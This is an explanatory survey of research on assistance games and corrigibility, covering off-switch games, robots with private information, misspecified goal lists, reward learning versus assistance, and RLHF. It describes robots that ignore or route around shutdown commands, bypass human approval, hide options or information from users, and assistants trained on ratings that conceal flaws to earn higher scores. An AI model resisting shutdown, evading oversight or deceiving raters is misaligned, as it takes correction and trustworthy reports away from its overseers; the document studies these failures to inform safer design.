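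Asking about every small step takes up a lot of someone's time. In the garage example, a question is worth asking only if the interruption loses less than 20 points, or less than 0.5 once the robot is 99% sure. The best robot therefore takes some actions without letting her object first, though it may still stop if she tells it to. That violates the strict definition of corrigibility, but few people would want a household robot that asked permission before picking up each mug. *The Oversight Game* (2025) treats deciding when to use limited human oversight as a separate problem from learning what people want.

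Freedman and Gleave point out that the robots in their examples mostly fail by pausing or being cautious, and are unlikely to carry out a plan that someone has just vetoed. They suggest studying degrees of corrigibility instead of treating it as all or nothing. This interpretation is based on a few small games, and how far it holds elsewhere is unknown.

A robot that keeps learning may eventually have no uncertainty left, and so no reason to defer. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others call this the problem of fully updated deference. Gleave commented that this may be acceptable if the robot has learned the person's preferences correctly. But a robot with a wrong model can become certain of the wrong thing, and Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) showed that such errors can remove the incentive to obey a shutdown command.

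### A robot that knows something the person doesn't

In the original game, the person knows exactly what the action is worth. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped this assumption in *Will an AI with Private Information Allow Itself to Be Switched Off?*. Their partially observable off-switch game has the same moves and shared reward, but each player sees only part of the situation. They found that the best robot sometimes bypasses the person, even when the person is perfectly rational.

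In one example, a person wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the robot has obtained code written for one of the two versions. She sees only which version her computer runs, and the robot sees only which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code gives a payoff of 0.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
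|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the robot always asks before running the code. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses, and on version 2.0 it is worth 2 on average, so she agrees. The pair averages (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 over the four cases. If the robot instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, she gives the same answers, but the pair also gets the 3 points for legacy code on version 1.0. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75, and no other pair of policies does as well.

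As in the original result, always waiting is optimal for the robot whenever the person sees everything it sees, even if neither of them sees the whole situation. When the robot sees everything the person sees, it never needs to wait. In the cases in between, the robot does not always wait more as the person learns more.

Garber and colleagues show this with a variant of the file game that has three equally likely versions and two types of code:

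| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If she sees only the first digit of the version number, the robot should always ask. She refuses on 1.0 and 1.1 and agrees on 2.0, and the pair's average payoff is 1. If she sees the whole number, the robot should ask about code B but run code A without asking, which raises the average to 4/3. Always asking would average only 7/6.

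This happens because, once she can tell version 1.1 from 1.0, she agrees to any code on 1.1, where the two types are worth 0.5 on average. Asking her about code A is therefore less useful, since it no longer prevents the loss of 2 on version 1.1 and she turns down the gain of 1 on version 1.0. Garber and colleagues also describe a game in which a robot defers less after it loses information.

If the robot can tell the human everything it has seen, always waiting is optimal again. In the first file game, one word ("legacy" or "modern") is enough, and the pair then averages 2.

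Limited communication between the robot and the person can make the robot wait less often. For any number of messages available to the robot, Garber and colleagues construct a game in which adding one more makes the best robot switch from always waiting to almost never waiting. Extra messages never lower the best reward the pair can earn, but they let the players divide the work in new ways, and the best division may be one in which the robot handles most cases alone. Restricting what the person can say may also make the robot wait less.

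Garber and colleagues argue that there is still reason to worry about these robots, even though by definition they earn as much of the shared reward as possible, because a reward function may leave out part of what people want. If the person cares about staying in control and the function doesn't count that, the extra 0.75 points in the file game may not be worth having. They leave open how often games like these arise in practice.

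Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proposes a robot whose deference does not depend on uncertainty. The robot has five separate objectives in a strict order of priority, including deferring to people and keeping the off switch within their reach. Nayebi claims to prove that such a robot is corrigible even in the partially observable off-switch game.

### When a helpful assistant hides information

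A robot with private information can also affect what the person sees. Emmons, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) asked in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* whether an assistant that fully shares her goals would ever keep information from her. They define an action as interfering with her observations if another action would have had the same effects on the world and the reward but given her more information.

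The best assistant often has no reason to interfere with what its user can observe. Suppose an assistant is installing software on a remote machine where logging is off, and the installation works half the time. The user can then run an experiment, which earns 1 if the installation worked and loses 2 if it didn't. Without a log, the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so she skips it and gets 0. If the assistant turns logging on, she runs the experiment only when the installation worked, and averages 0.5. The best assistant therefore turns logging on, even though the log reveals its failures. Under reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on a reward learned from people's ratings, an assistant can gain by hiding errors, because it is rewarded for appearing to do well.

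Emmons and colleagues found three situations in which even a perfectly aligned assistant interferes.

**The assistant has information it can't share.** A person asks her computer to list the available versions of CUDA, a toolkit for programming graphics processors. Only some versions work with her other software, and the assistant can tell which ones but she can't. If it can't send her a message, its best move is to delete the incompatible versions from the list, so that whatever she picks will work. It has no incentive to hide versions if it has no private information or can tell her which ones work.

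Whether this counts as hiding anything depends on what she knows about the assistant. If she knows that it removes incompatible versions, she can learn something from the short list that she couldn't learn from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that some optimal pair of policies always avoids interference in this broader sense, which assumes she interprets what she sees using her knowledge of the assistant's whole policy. The result doesn't protect someone who doesn't know the policy.

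An assistant may have reason to mislead a person in order to learn her preferences. Suppose she is choosing between two computers on a shared cluster. She cares a lot about whether a machine is built for graphics processors or ordinary ones, and a little about the brand of processor. Both machines are built for ordinary processors, so her choice would reveal only her taste in brands. If the assistant will later have to choose a machine for her, it can gain by making one of the two look like a graphics machine and watching which she picks.

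This incentive disappears if she acts optimally, for example by using her choice as a code for her stronger preference. She and the robot would have to agree on the code in advance, which Emmons and colleagues consider implausible. The incentive also disappears if the two can talk freely with each other.

Suppose a person who makes mistakes has to choose between two settings for a command. One is better by either 1 point or 7, with equal probability. The full manual gives the better setting and the size of the difference, while a short summary gives only the better setting. She therefore chooses based on an average difference of 4 points if she reads the summary, and on the actual difference, 1 or 7, if she reads the manual.

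Under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, she earns about 3.93 points with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, because she often gets the 1-point decision wrong. The best assistant therefore shows her the summary, although neither of them has any private information. If she were perfectly rational, the assistant would have no reason to prefer the summary. The same is true in this example if β is below about 0.77, because a very error-prone person gains more from seeing that one decision is worth 7 points than she loses from seeing that another is worth only 1.

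Emmons and colleagues also simulated a person choosing among five products, each with one quality that she could see and another that only the assistant could sometimes see. The assistant couldn't speak, but it could hide products from her. When she chose almost at random, it did best to hide four of the five, in effect choosing for her. When she chose well and the assistant had no private information, every product it hid lowered the reward. The more qualities the assistant could see, the more products it did best to hide, until the loss of her knowledge from hiding another outweighed the gain from using its own.

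## A robot whose list of possible goals is wrong

The off-switch theorem assumes that the robot's list of possible goals includes what the person wants. If it doesn't, the robot can become sure of the wrong goal.

Suppose a kitchen robot thinks its owner is equally likely to want tea or coffee, but she wants hot chocolate. Every morning she has four things within reach and picks up the milk. The robot expects someone who wants coffee to do this 20% of the time, and someone who wants tea to do it 10% of the time. Someone who wants hot chocolate would do it 90% of the time, but the robot has given that goal a prior of zero. Before rescaling, Bayes' rule gives

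coffee 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, tea 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, hot chocolate 0 × 0.9 = 0.

After rescaling, coffee has a probability of 67%. After ten such mornings it is 1,024 times as likely as tea, so the robot is 99.9% sure of it, even though coffee explains her behaviour badly. Bayes' rule only compares the listed goals with each other, and no evidence can raise a probability of zero. If the robot had given hot chocolate a prior of one in a million, ten mornings would have raised it to about 87%.

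The robot cannot learn a goal that is missing from its list, even if the person teaches perfectly. It may also fail to learn a goal that is on the list, as Lazarski and Fernández Fisac showed with their inference ceiling.

### Obeying orders or inferring preferences

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines when a robot should follow orders and when it should act on what it has inferred about the person. In each round of the paper's game, the person orders an action, and the robot either carries it out or does something else. An action's reward is a weighted sum of its features, such as speed and noise, and only the person knows the weights. The paper measures the robot's obedience, the probability that it follows an order, and its autonomy advantage, the average extra reward it earns compared with following every order.

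If the robot's model is correct, the best robot infers the weights from past orders, and its autonomy advantage is never negative. The advantage is zero only if the person always gives the best order. For example, a robot that knows its owner takes sugar in her coffee can treat an order for salt as a slip. The more mistakes she makes, the more the robot eventually gains by not obeying blindly, though it also learns her preferences more slowly. In the long run, it follows only the orders that are best for her.

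This changes if the robot's model leaves out a feature that she cares about. Suppose a robot vacuum has slow, medium and fast settings, but its model of her preferences includes only speed. If it thinks she likes speed, fast is best, and if it thinks she dislikes speed, slow is best. Medium is never the single best setting, whatever weight the robot gives speed, so it will never obey an order to use medium, even if she chose it as a compromise between speed and noise.

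In simulations with ten actions per round, robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have, and their autonomy advantage could turn negative, meaning that blind obedience would have been better. Robots with superfluous features obeyed more than a robot with the right model, but they still eventually reached the maximum advantage because the true weights were among those they considered. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err towards too many features. In his thesis, Hadfield-Menell calls the effect of an incomplete model persistent misalignment, because the robot keeps taking suboptimal actions with positive probability indefinitely.

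Getting the person's error rate wrong can do less damage. Some robots ignore the prior and use the maximum likelihood estimate, the set of weights that makes her orders most probable. If such a robot overestimates her noise by a factor of two, all its estimated weights double, but the ranking of actions stays the same. The theoretically optimal robot also uses a prior, so the same error can change what it does.

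The robot can also use the maximum likelihood estimate to detect missing features. If its model is right, the best action according to an estimate based on a single order will almost always be the action the person ordered. The robot can obey for the first ten rounds and check how often the two match. If they often differ, as they would for a vacuum told to use its medium setting, the robot keeps obeying. In simulation, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and about as well when none were.

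### Shutdown commands that a faulty robot ignores

Carey used a similar game to show that an error in the robot's model can make it ignore a shutdown command. θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A safe plan always earns 1, and a risky plan earns 2 − 52θ, which is 2 when θ = 0 and −50 when θ = 1. The robot has a 10% chance of having a sign error that makes it value the risky plan at 2 + 52θ, which is 2 or 54. A robot with this bug always chooses the risky plan, whatever the person orders. The bug and θ = 1 occur together 5% of the time, which contributes −2.5 to the average reward. Even if the better plan is chosen in every other case, the average is −1.05.

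Carey then adds an off switch that the person can use partway through the risky plan. Shutting down earns 0. The robot with the bug thinks that continuing is worth either 2 or 54, so it continues even if it learns something about θ from a shutdown order.

Carey notes that a wrong prior can cause the same problem. If a robot has the correct reward function but gives θ = 1 a probability of zero, it values continuing at 2 and shutting down at 0. It expects people to give random orders now and then, so it can dismiss the shutdown order as a mistake.

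Hard-coding the robot to obey shutdown orders helps, because the person can order the safe plan and shut the robot down if it starts the risky one. She then earns 1 with a sound robot and 0 with a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But the robot may be able to avoid the place where the switch works and still carry out the risky plan. Carey considers four versions of this game, which differ in the robot's reward for shutting down and its penalty for taking the detour.

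| Robot's reward for shutting down | What the faulty robot does | Best average for the person |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | takes the detour, because people sometimes order a shutdown by mistake | negative |
| a large bonus | shuts down, but so does a sound robot | 0 |
| whatever it expected from continuing, with a slightly costly detour | lets her shut it down | positive |
| whatever it expected from continuing, with a slightly profitable detour | takes the detour | negative |

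The last two rows use utility indifference, which aims to make the robot neither seek nor avoid shutdown. The result depends on trivial details, such as whether the robot could find some other use for the switch's parts. If designers make the robot exactly indifferent, its choice is undefined. If they break ties in favour of the person, it defers to her whenever it could shut down, which defeats the purpose of giving it any autonomy.

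Carey chose the size and probability of these errors by hand, so the games don't measure how often real systems would fail this way. They show that the earlier guarantees in the off-switch game and the theorems of Milli and colleagues depend on the robot's belief about θ being correct given the evidence. A bug in the reward function or the prior breaks that assumption.

A robot can also pass the test for missing features and still be wrong. Suppose it treats a good action and a bad one as the same action, and always performs the bad one. Its predictions of the person's orders will look perfect. If the good action is shutting down, the robot may ignore shutdown orders forever.

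Carey proposes a small, separate shutdown module whose code engineers could verify rigorously. It should work even if the prior, the reward function or the list of actions is wrong. The rest of the robot should have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and a small incentive to keep it. Carey thinks such a system is feasible but does not construct one, and his games suggest that the incentives are harder to get right than the module. Nayebi's ranked objectives similarly separate deference from the task reward, so a sign error in the task reward should not outweigh deference. An error in the deference objective itself would still be dangerous.

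### What happens when the robot has learned everything

Fully updated deference is a problem even for a robot without a bug. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with a robot that thinks people are equally likely to want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer lunges for the off switch. The robot rules out blue paperclips, which leaves the other two goals at 50% each.

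If the robot guesses between the two goals, it expects to achieve half of what is possible. If people left to themselves would achieve 70%, shutting down is better than guessing. But the robot could also refuse to shut down, find out which goal is right and pursue it. This yields nearly 100% if learning takes little effort and the robot is very capable. The robot can foresee this while it is still uncertain, so its present uncertainty doesn't make it obey. The robot in the 100-round game in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* ignored a shutdown order for much the same reason.

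People lose nothing by the refusal if they want red paperclips or yellow staples. But if they want something else, the robot will settle on one of those two goals anyway and resist anyone who tries to stop it.

The post includes an exchange between Stuart Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the original argument. Russell replied that a robot in an assistance game should start from a weak prior and converge gradually, asking permission and acting cautiously as it learns. He said it could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had given every other goal a probability of zero. He also said that a robot that planned only to keep observing would still let people stop it, unless it was certain that observing was harmless. If the robot learned a slightly wrong goal, so that people got 99.9% of what was possible, he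 thought they would probably still be far better off than without the robot.

Yudkowsky answered that a robot stops learning when more evidence is no longer worth the effort of gathering it, which can happen long before it is certain. He expects any learning rule people now know how to write would then leave the robot with a goal far from human values. A robot with a perfect rule would never need correcting, but if people made a mistake in the rule, they couldn't correct the robot.

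Russell's point about observing is sound if the robot's list of possible goals is right. An order to shut down is then evidence that observing does some harm, perhaps because the robot is blocking a railway line. But if observing is harmless under every goal on the list, the robot can't draw that conclusion, and it will treat the order as Carey's faulty robot does. Astral Codex Ten likewise concludes that the disagreement is about whether the robot could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct.

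The 99.9% argument is weaker because it measures the error in the list by its result, and a small omission can cause a large loss. Hadfield-Menell gives general conditions under which optimizing any fixed but incomplete description of someone's preferences leads to arbitrarily large losses, because the listed and unlisted things compete for the same resources. For example, a robot that values a clean house but not its owner's sleep has no reason to stop vacuuming at night.

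Yudkowsky's prediction about learning rules is also unproven. His argument shows that uncertainty can't replace a good prior, but not that uncertainty is useless, because a robot that expects learning to take a lot of time or resources may still do best by deferring. *The Specification Trap* (2025) extends the objection to the robot's assumption that a utility function is the right way to represent what a person values, since the robot is unsure only about which utility function she has.

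### Noticing that no goal fits

A robot could guard against a wrong list of goals by checking whether any goal on it explains what the person does. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) does this by having the robot estimate β, the person's rationality, together with her goal θ. The estimate of β is high for a goal that explains her behaviour well, so if it is low for every goal, the list is probably missing her actual goal.

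The kitchen robot could use a simple version of this check. Suppose it adds a third possibility, that she picks among the four things at random (β = 0), and starts with all three equally likely. She would pick the milk with probability 25% if she were choosing at random, and 20% if she wanted coffee. After ten mornings the robot is 90% sure that neither tea nor coffee explains her choices. That is enough to keep it from starting to make coffee, though it still doesn't know that she wants hot chocolate.

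Bobu and colleagues also applied the idea to a robot arm that people correct by pushing it. The robot works out the smallest push that would have had the same effect on the features it knows. If the person pushed much harder, or mostly in another direction, she was probably trying to change something else. The robot then updates its weights by

θ′ = θ − α · p · (Φ′ − Φ),

where Φ and Φ′ are the feature values of its path before and after the push, α is the size of the learning step, and p is the probability that a feature on the list explains the push. When p is 0, the robot learns nothing from it.

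In a study with 12 people, a robot arm carried a cup either too high above the table or at the wrong angle, and participants pushed the arm to correct it. When the robot had no feature for the error, a version that treated every push as reliable evidence of what the person wanted learned things participants had not meant to teach. For example, it changed how high it carried the cup when they were only trying to straighten it. The version that estimated β ended up significantly closer to the desired behaviour, and participants noticed less unintended learning. When the robot had the right feature, the two versions performed about equally well.

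The check can fail when a wrong goal happens to explain the person's behavior. In another test, 12 people guided the arm to keep a cup of coffee away from their bodies, a goal the robot had no feature for. From one starting position, some of their paths also stayed clear of a laptop. The robot did have a feature for that, so it became highly confident that these people wanted to protect the laptop. Other paths from the same position did not match that goal, so pooling the paths of all 12 people lowered its confidence. The method also can't tell a missing goal from a wrong model of human behavior, because both make the person look irrational.

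Recent work builds on this idea but still needs a list. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) notes that earlier methods learn from a correction only after it happens, and also uses when a person chooses to intervene as a clue to her goal. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, targeted requests recovered people's rewards significantly better than random ones. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) also starts by detecting features that the person's teaching left unclear. It uses them to correct the robot's belief and to choose which preferences to ask about, but it assumes that the robot already has a set of candidate features. These methods help when the robot has learned too little about a feature it already has, but they don't by themselves supply a missing one.

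### Longer lists

Another defence is to make the list so broad that it probably contains the true goal. The Minecraft building game in *AssistanceZero* (2025) has about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, whereas most earlier assistance games had only a few. But the designers still chose the distribution that the goals come from. The theory in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* also assumes a fixed set of goals.

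Other researchers let the list grow while the robot is working. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) uses a language model to propose new goals from a conversation, rank them and drop those that no longer fit. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) combines what a person says with what she does, and reports significantly better results on open-ended goals than the first method, or than speech or actions alone. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses spoken or written corrections to specify features, on the grounds that designers often can't know them all before deployment. Language suits this task because a person can name something the robot has never considered, as the kitchen robot's owner could by saying "hot chocolate".

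A longer list makes it harder to detect that a goal is missing. Bobu and colleagues call this the biggest limitation of their method, because with enough possible goals there may always be one that explains what the person just did. The robot then needs many varied examples to rule out every wrong goal. Extending the list with a language model has the same weakness, and a goal that neither the model nor the person brings up still gets no probability.

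## Baking a pie: assistance compared with learning the reward first

Extending the list of goals does not settle when the robot should work out which one is right. Many systems do this before they act. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020) compares these systems with a robot that learns while it works. Rohin Shah, the paper's first author, said on the reinforcement learning podcast TalkRL that the paper's model was not new. He wanted to explain why he preferred the models of Fern and colleagues and of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues to the alternatives.

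Shah describes the usual alternative, reward learning, as two modules, one that works out what the person wants and one that tries to achieve it. In assistance, a single planner does both, so it can treat learning about θ as one more action that may help later.

### Fixing the person's policy

The comparison starts with an assistance game in which the human's policy πᴴ is fixed, so only the robot's policy is left to choose. This is called an assistance problem, and its solution is the robot's best response to πᴴ.

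As in the hidden-goal MDP of Fern and colleagues, the person is then part of the robot's environment. That makes the problem a POMDP, which *AssistanceZero* calls an assistance POMDP. Its hidden state is the pair (s, θ). If the robot takes action aᴿ, the next state is s′ with probability

Σ πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ) · T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ),

where the sum runs over the human's actions. θ never changes. The robot sees the new state and what she did, and updates its belief about θ by Bayes' rule. If the state includes the question that the robot has just asked, πᴴ also covers how she answers.

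This planner chooses only among the robot's own actions, whereas the coordinator plans for both players. But the person no longer adapts to the robot's policy, so she teaches only if the designer has written teaching into πᴴ.

### Reward learning as a special case

In reward learning, the robot first interacts with the person and assigns a probability to each possible reward function. It then maximizes expected reward under those probabilities and learns nothing more. In active reward learning, the robot also chooses which questions to ask in the first phase.

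Shah and his co-authors proved that active reward learning is equivalent to an assistance problem with two restrictions. The problem must be communicative, meaning the person's actions carry information but don't affect the world, and all the communication must happen before the robot does any work.

A reward learning problem becomes an assistance problem of this kind if each question is a robot action, each answer is a human action, the kitchen stays unchanged until the last answer, and the person does nothing after that. Any way of asking and then acting earns the same reward in both problems. An assistance problem of this kind can also be turned into a reward learning problem, because once the person stops providing information, the robot's belief about θ stays the same, and the best it can do is maximize expected reward under that belief. The office-supplies game has the two phases but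 isn't communicative, because the items the person makes count towards the reward.

Reward learning therefore can't beat assistance if both robots plan optimally with the same correct human model. The assistant could always ask all its questions first, and it will do something else only if that has a higher expected reward. The robot in the off-switch game waits for a person's approval, but a reward-learning robot in its second phase has no reason to, because nothing the person does can change its belief. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley regards the flow of information about preferences while the machine is running as a key characteristic of its approach, and describes assistance games as one formal version of that approach (CHAI 2020).

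### Making the crust before asking

In Shah's main example, Alice wants a pie but is at the office, where the robot can't reach her. The robot doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry. The crust is the same for all three, so an assistive robot makes the crust, waits for Alice to come home, asks which filling she wants and adds it. A two-phase learner can't make a plan that depends on an answer it doesn't have yet, because it has to finish asking before it starts baking.

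Suppose the crust takes an hour, the filling and baking take another hour, and Alice gets home in an hour. The three fillings are equally likely. The right pie is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and the value falls by 10% for each hour of waiting.

| The robot's plan | Pie ready after | Right filling | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| guess and start baking | 2 hours | 1 time in 3 | 0.27 |
| wait, ask, then bake | 3 hours | always | 0.73 |
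| make the crust, ask, then fill it | 2 hours | always | 0.81 |

A two-phase learner has only the first two options. A designer could add a "crust first" rule by hand, but would have to foresee every similar case. The shared-autonomy robot that uses hindsight optimization would also make the crust early, but it would never ask about the filling.

*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) studies a general version of this situation, in which the robot learns the true reward function after some time t and can't learn anything about it earlier. Until then, the robot should maximize

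E[ Σ γᵏ R_θ(s_k) ] + γᵗ · E[ V_θ(s_t) ].

The sum covers the steps k before t, and both averages run over θ. V_θ(s_t) is the most reward the robot could still earn from state s_t if θ were the true parameter. The second term therefore favours states from which the robot can still do well for many goals. If the crust is ready when Alice gets home, V is 0.9 for every filling, because the pie is an hour away. If the robot has made a crust that suits only apple pie, V is 0.9 for apple and 0.81 for the other two, an average of 0.84. If the robot has done nothing, V is 0.81 for all three.

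### Asking only what matters

Shah also describes a newly switched-on household robot that tries to learn Alice's reward function. It asks when she likes to eat dinner, which is sensible, but then asks what colour she would paint her house and where she would hide if aliens from Mars landed. All three answers would give it information about θ. The learning module can't determine which of them will matter, because only the other module deals with the robot's actions.

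If eight house colours are equally likely, asking about the paint gives 3 bits of information, and asking about the filling gives about 1.6. A robot that maximizes information about θ would therefore ask about the paint first. The answer would not help it bake today's pie, whereas knowing the filling would raise its chance of baking the right pie from one in three to certainty.

Designers can fix part of this problem within the two-phase approach. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) simulated a robot arm that learned where to hold a spoon for a patient by asking which of several options was better. The reward function was meant for a different model of arm. Three methods that took the second arm into account when choosing questions recovered the true reward better than a method that only maximized information.

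This works if the designers know in advance where the robot will use its reward function. An assistant can instead wait to ask a question until the answer matters. Shah's robot would ask about hiding places only if it learned that the Martians were on their way. Suppose there are 20 such questions and each has a 5% chance of mattering. A two-phase robot has to ask all 20 or risk acting without an answer it needs, while an assistant asks one on average.

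### Learning from ordinary kitchen work

The third benefit is that the robot can learn without asking questions. In Shah's example, the robot starts by putting dirty dishes in the dishwasher, which is obviously useful. Meanwhile, Alice collects the ingredients for a pie. The robot notices and gets out the mixing bowl and the egg beater.

A reward learner could also learn from watching Alice, but it would have to watch her bake a whole cake from scratch and infer what she was trying to do before it could help her the next time. If she makes something different every time, it always learns what she wanted too late to help. The assistant can help with the first cake if it knows enough about kitchens, and about what people tend to want in them, to act on partial evidence.

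*Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (2019) tested this kind of learning with simulated agents on a grid. Two agents earned 1 point for each object they collected from one class and lost 1 point for each from another. Only one agent, the principal, knew which class was which. In one experiment, the researchers hid more from the assistant to test whether it would look for information. The pair averaged 4.7 points, of which the assistant earned 1.9.

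People often suggested to Shah that the two modules take turns, with the robot spending ten steps learning, ten acting, then ten learning again. Shah's paper calls this interactive reward learning and argues that it doesn't solve the problem, because during each acting turn the robot still plans as if it will never learn anything more. In Alice's kitchen, it would plan a complete pie with a guessed filling, such as apple. Unless the turn happened to end by the time the crust was done, the robot would add the apples without knowing whether Alice wanted them.

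A robot can gain more by choosing its actions partly for what they will reveal about the person's goal. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) describes a maze in which a person walks to a target that only she knows, and the learner helps by unlocking doors. She sees which doors are open before she sets off, so the learner can choose a layout in which different targets call for different routes, and her route then reveals the target. In the experiments, the learner estimated the reward function much better than standard IRL, in which the person is observed in one fixed environment.

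### What assistance costs

All these comparisons assume robots that plan optimally. Shah said in the interview that the paper is about whether optimal behaviour is what people want, not how to achieve it. He accepts that computing optimal behaviour is intractable in general, because the robot has to keep a probability for every reward function Alice might have and update them all as she acts.

Planning is also harder. A robot that expects to learn nothing more, in a predictable kitchen, can plan ten steps as a list of ten actions. If it expects Alice to do one of three things after each step, its plan needs an action for every sequence of things she might have done so far, 29,524 in all. *Human-AI Collaboration*, a post on the alignment forums, describes how researchers responded to this difficulty. Most researchers working on assistance games studied how to learn preferences, usually with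 a single agent, while others studied how to coordinate with a person whose reward function the agent already knows.

More recent work weakens the computational objection. *AssistanceZero* finds good, though not provably optimal, policies in its Minecraft game. Its method separates predicting from acting. Its researchers think a standard algorithm failed in the same game because it had to learn both at once from very noisy rewards. This differs from the separation Shah criticizes, because the planner uses the predictions at every step and they keep changing as the person acts. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* also offers efficient methods, but not for long tasks like baking.

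The other drawback of assistance is that it depends more heavily on the human model. A reward learner needs one too, but only to interpret answers to questions that its designers have chosen, such as "apple or cherry?". An assistant needs a model of everything Alice might do in the kitchen, including how she reacts to the robot. *AssistanceZero* likewise notes that an assistant that misunderstands how people communicate what they want could do badly with real users, even if it does well with simulated ones.

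### Why a separate reward function can be useful

A reward learner produces a reward function that people can examine before the robot acts on it. If the first phase ends with a table that values cherry pie at −1, Alice can correct the table before the robot bakes anything. If the reward function is a neural network, nobody can read it like a table, but engineers can still test it on sample pies. Engineers could also inspect an assistant's belief, but that belief and the plans based on it change with everything Alice does.

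Another robot can also use the learned reward function, as in the spoon experiment, so the reward learner's questions that were irrelevant to the pie can become an advantage. If Alice later buys a robot that paints houses, it can use her answer about colours, which an assistant that asked only about pies would not have.

Reusing a learned reward function also carries a risk, because a function learned in one kitchen may partly describe that kitchen. Kleine Büning and colleagues illustrate this with three mazes in which a person has the same goal but takes different routes. When they applied a standard Bayesian version of IRL to each maze separately, it inferred a different reward function each time, although the true one hadn't changed.

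### Training on ratings

RLHF is the most widely used form of reward learning. People compare or rate a model's answers, and developers train a reward model to predict those judgements. They then train the assistant to maximize the predicted score. RLHF has two phases because the raters finish before users start working with the assistant. Repeating the cycle gives the version that alternates between the two phases. Users give the assistant information when they write to it, but according to *AssistanceZero*, training for highly rated single answers gives it little reason to remain uncertain about their goals or ask what they mean.

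*AssistanceZero* presents assistance games as an alternative to RLHF, while Emmons and colleagues write that RLHF can be seen as an algorithm for solving them. Shah's equivalence result explains both descriptions, because learning a reward and then maximizing it solves an assistance game in which all the communication comes first.

The most serious criticism of RLHF is that it gives assistants a reason to deceive. Suppose a robot's oven burns the base of one pie in five. The robot can serve the pie in its dish, so that the rater sees only the top, or turn it out and show the base. The rater gives 1 to a pie that looks good and 0 to one that looks burnt. Serving in the dish earns an average rating of 1, and showing the base earns 0.8, so training on ratings favours serving pies in the dish.

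Now let the reward be what the pie is worth to the person who gets it: 1 if it is good, −1 if she bites into a burnt one, and 0 if she sees the burn and throws it away. Serving the pie in the dish then has an expected reward of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and showing her the base has 0.8, so an assistant that maximizes expected reward shows her the base. *AssistanceZero* argues more generally that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive because the assistant's performance depends on the true reward function and not on human feedback. For the claim that raters can be fooled, it cites Lang and colleagues (2024) and Williams and colleagues (2025). Emmons and colleagues describe the Lang paper as a proof about RLHF when people see only part of what happens.

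Bayes' rule gives a further reason. θ is fixed, so the assistant can't change what Alice wants, only what it believes. If it now gives cherry a probability of 1/3, its probability for cherry after any action will still be 1/3 on average. It therefore can't plan to convince itself that she is happy, whereas an assistant trained on ratings can plan to raise its score.

The argument depends on two conditions, the first being that the human model is right. The rated robot goes wrong because its reward model treats a rating as a measurement of the pie. If a reward learner's human model accounted for the rater not seeing the base, the learner would give little weight to a high rating for a pie in its dish, even with two separate phases. An assistant that took every polite smile as proof of a good pie would learn the wrong θ, though it would have no reason to seek smiles for their own sake.

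The second condition is that the true reward is available during training. In the Minecraft game, the designers choose the house plan, so the computer can score every block. Nobody has such a plan for what a real user wants, so designers would have to invent goals and simulate people pursuing them. The 2025 study doesn't test the claim about deception either. Its participants built houses alone, with an expert human, or with an assistant trained either by imitation or on the game, and none of those assistants learned from ratings.

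An assistant may hide things even when it isn't trying to look good. Emmons and colleagues describe one that deletes incompatible software versions from a list. A user who finds a short list can't easily tell whether the assistant removed items to help her or to hide a failure.

Shah separates how to train a system from how it should behave. His paper is about behaviour, and he said developers could use human feedback to train a system that acts like an assistant in his sense. For example, people could judge a whole evening in the kitchen, including whether the robot made the crust first and asked about the filling when Alice came home. He added that he would keep arguing for this kind of behaviour at DeepMind, where he worked, but considered algorithms for solving the formal model directly a lower priority.

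## One robot and several people with different preferences

The robot in Shah's kitchen serves only Alice. If she shares the house with Bob, who wants a different pie, no single θ describes what the robot should aim for. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the model to this case. Each principal, a person on whose behalf the robot acts, has a private reward function, and the robot tries to maximize some combination of these functions, usually their sum.

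With several people, the game is no longer fully cooperative. The robot tries to maximize the total of their payoffs, while each person tries to maximize her own, so she may gain by misleading the robot. A person playing alone with the robot has no reason to do this.

### Exaggerating to a robot that averages

Fickinger and colleagues study a simple version called the bandit apprentice game, named after the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. Each person knows how much each machine pays her, and the same machine can pay different people different amounts. The robot first watches people pull the arms, seeing which arm each person chooses but not what she receives. It then pulls an arm itself, trying to maximize the sum of everyone's payoffs.

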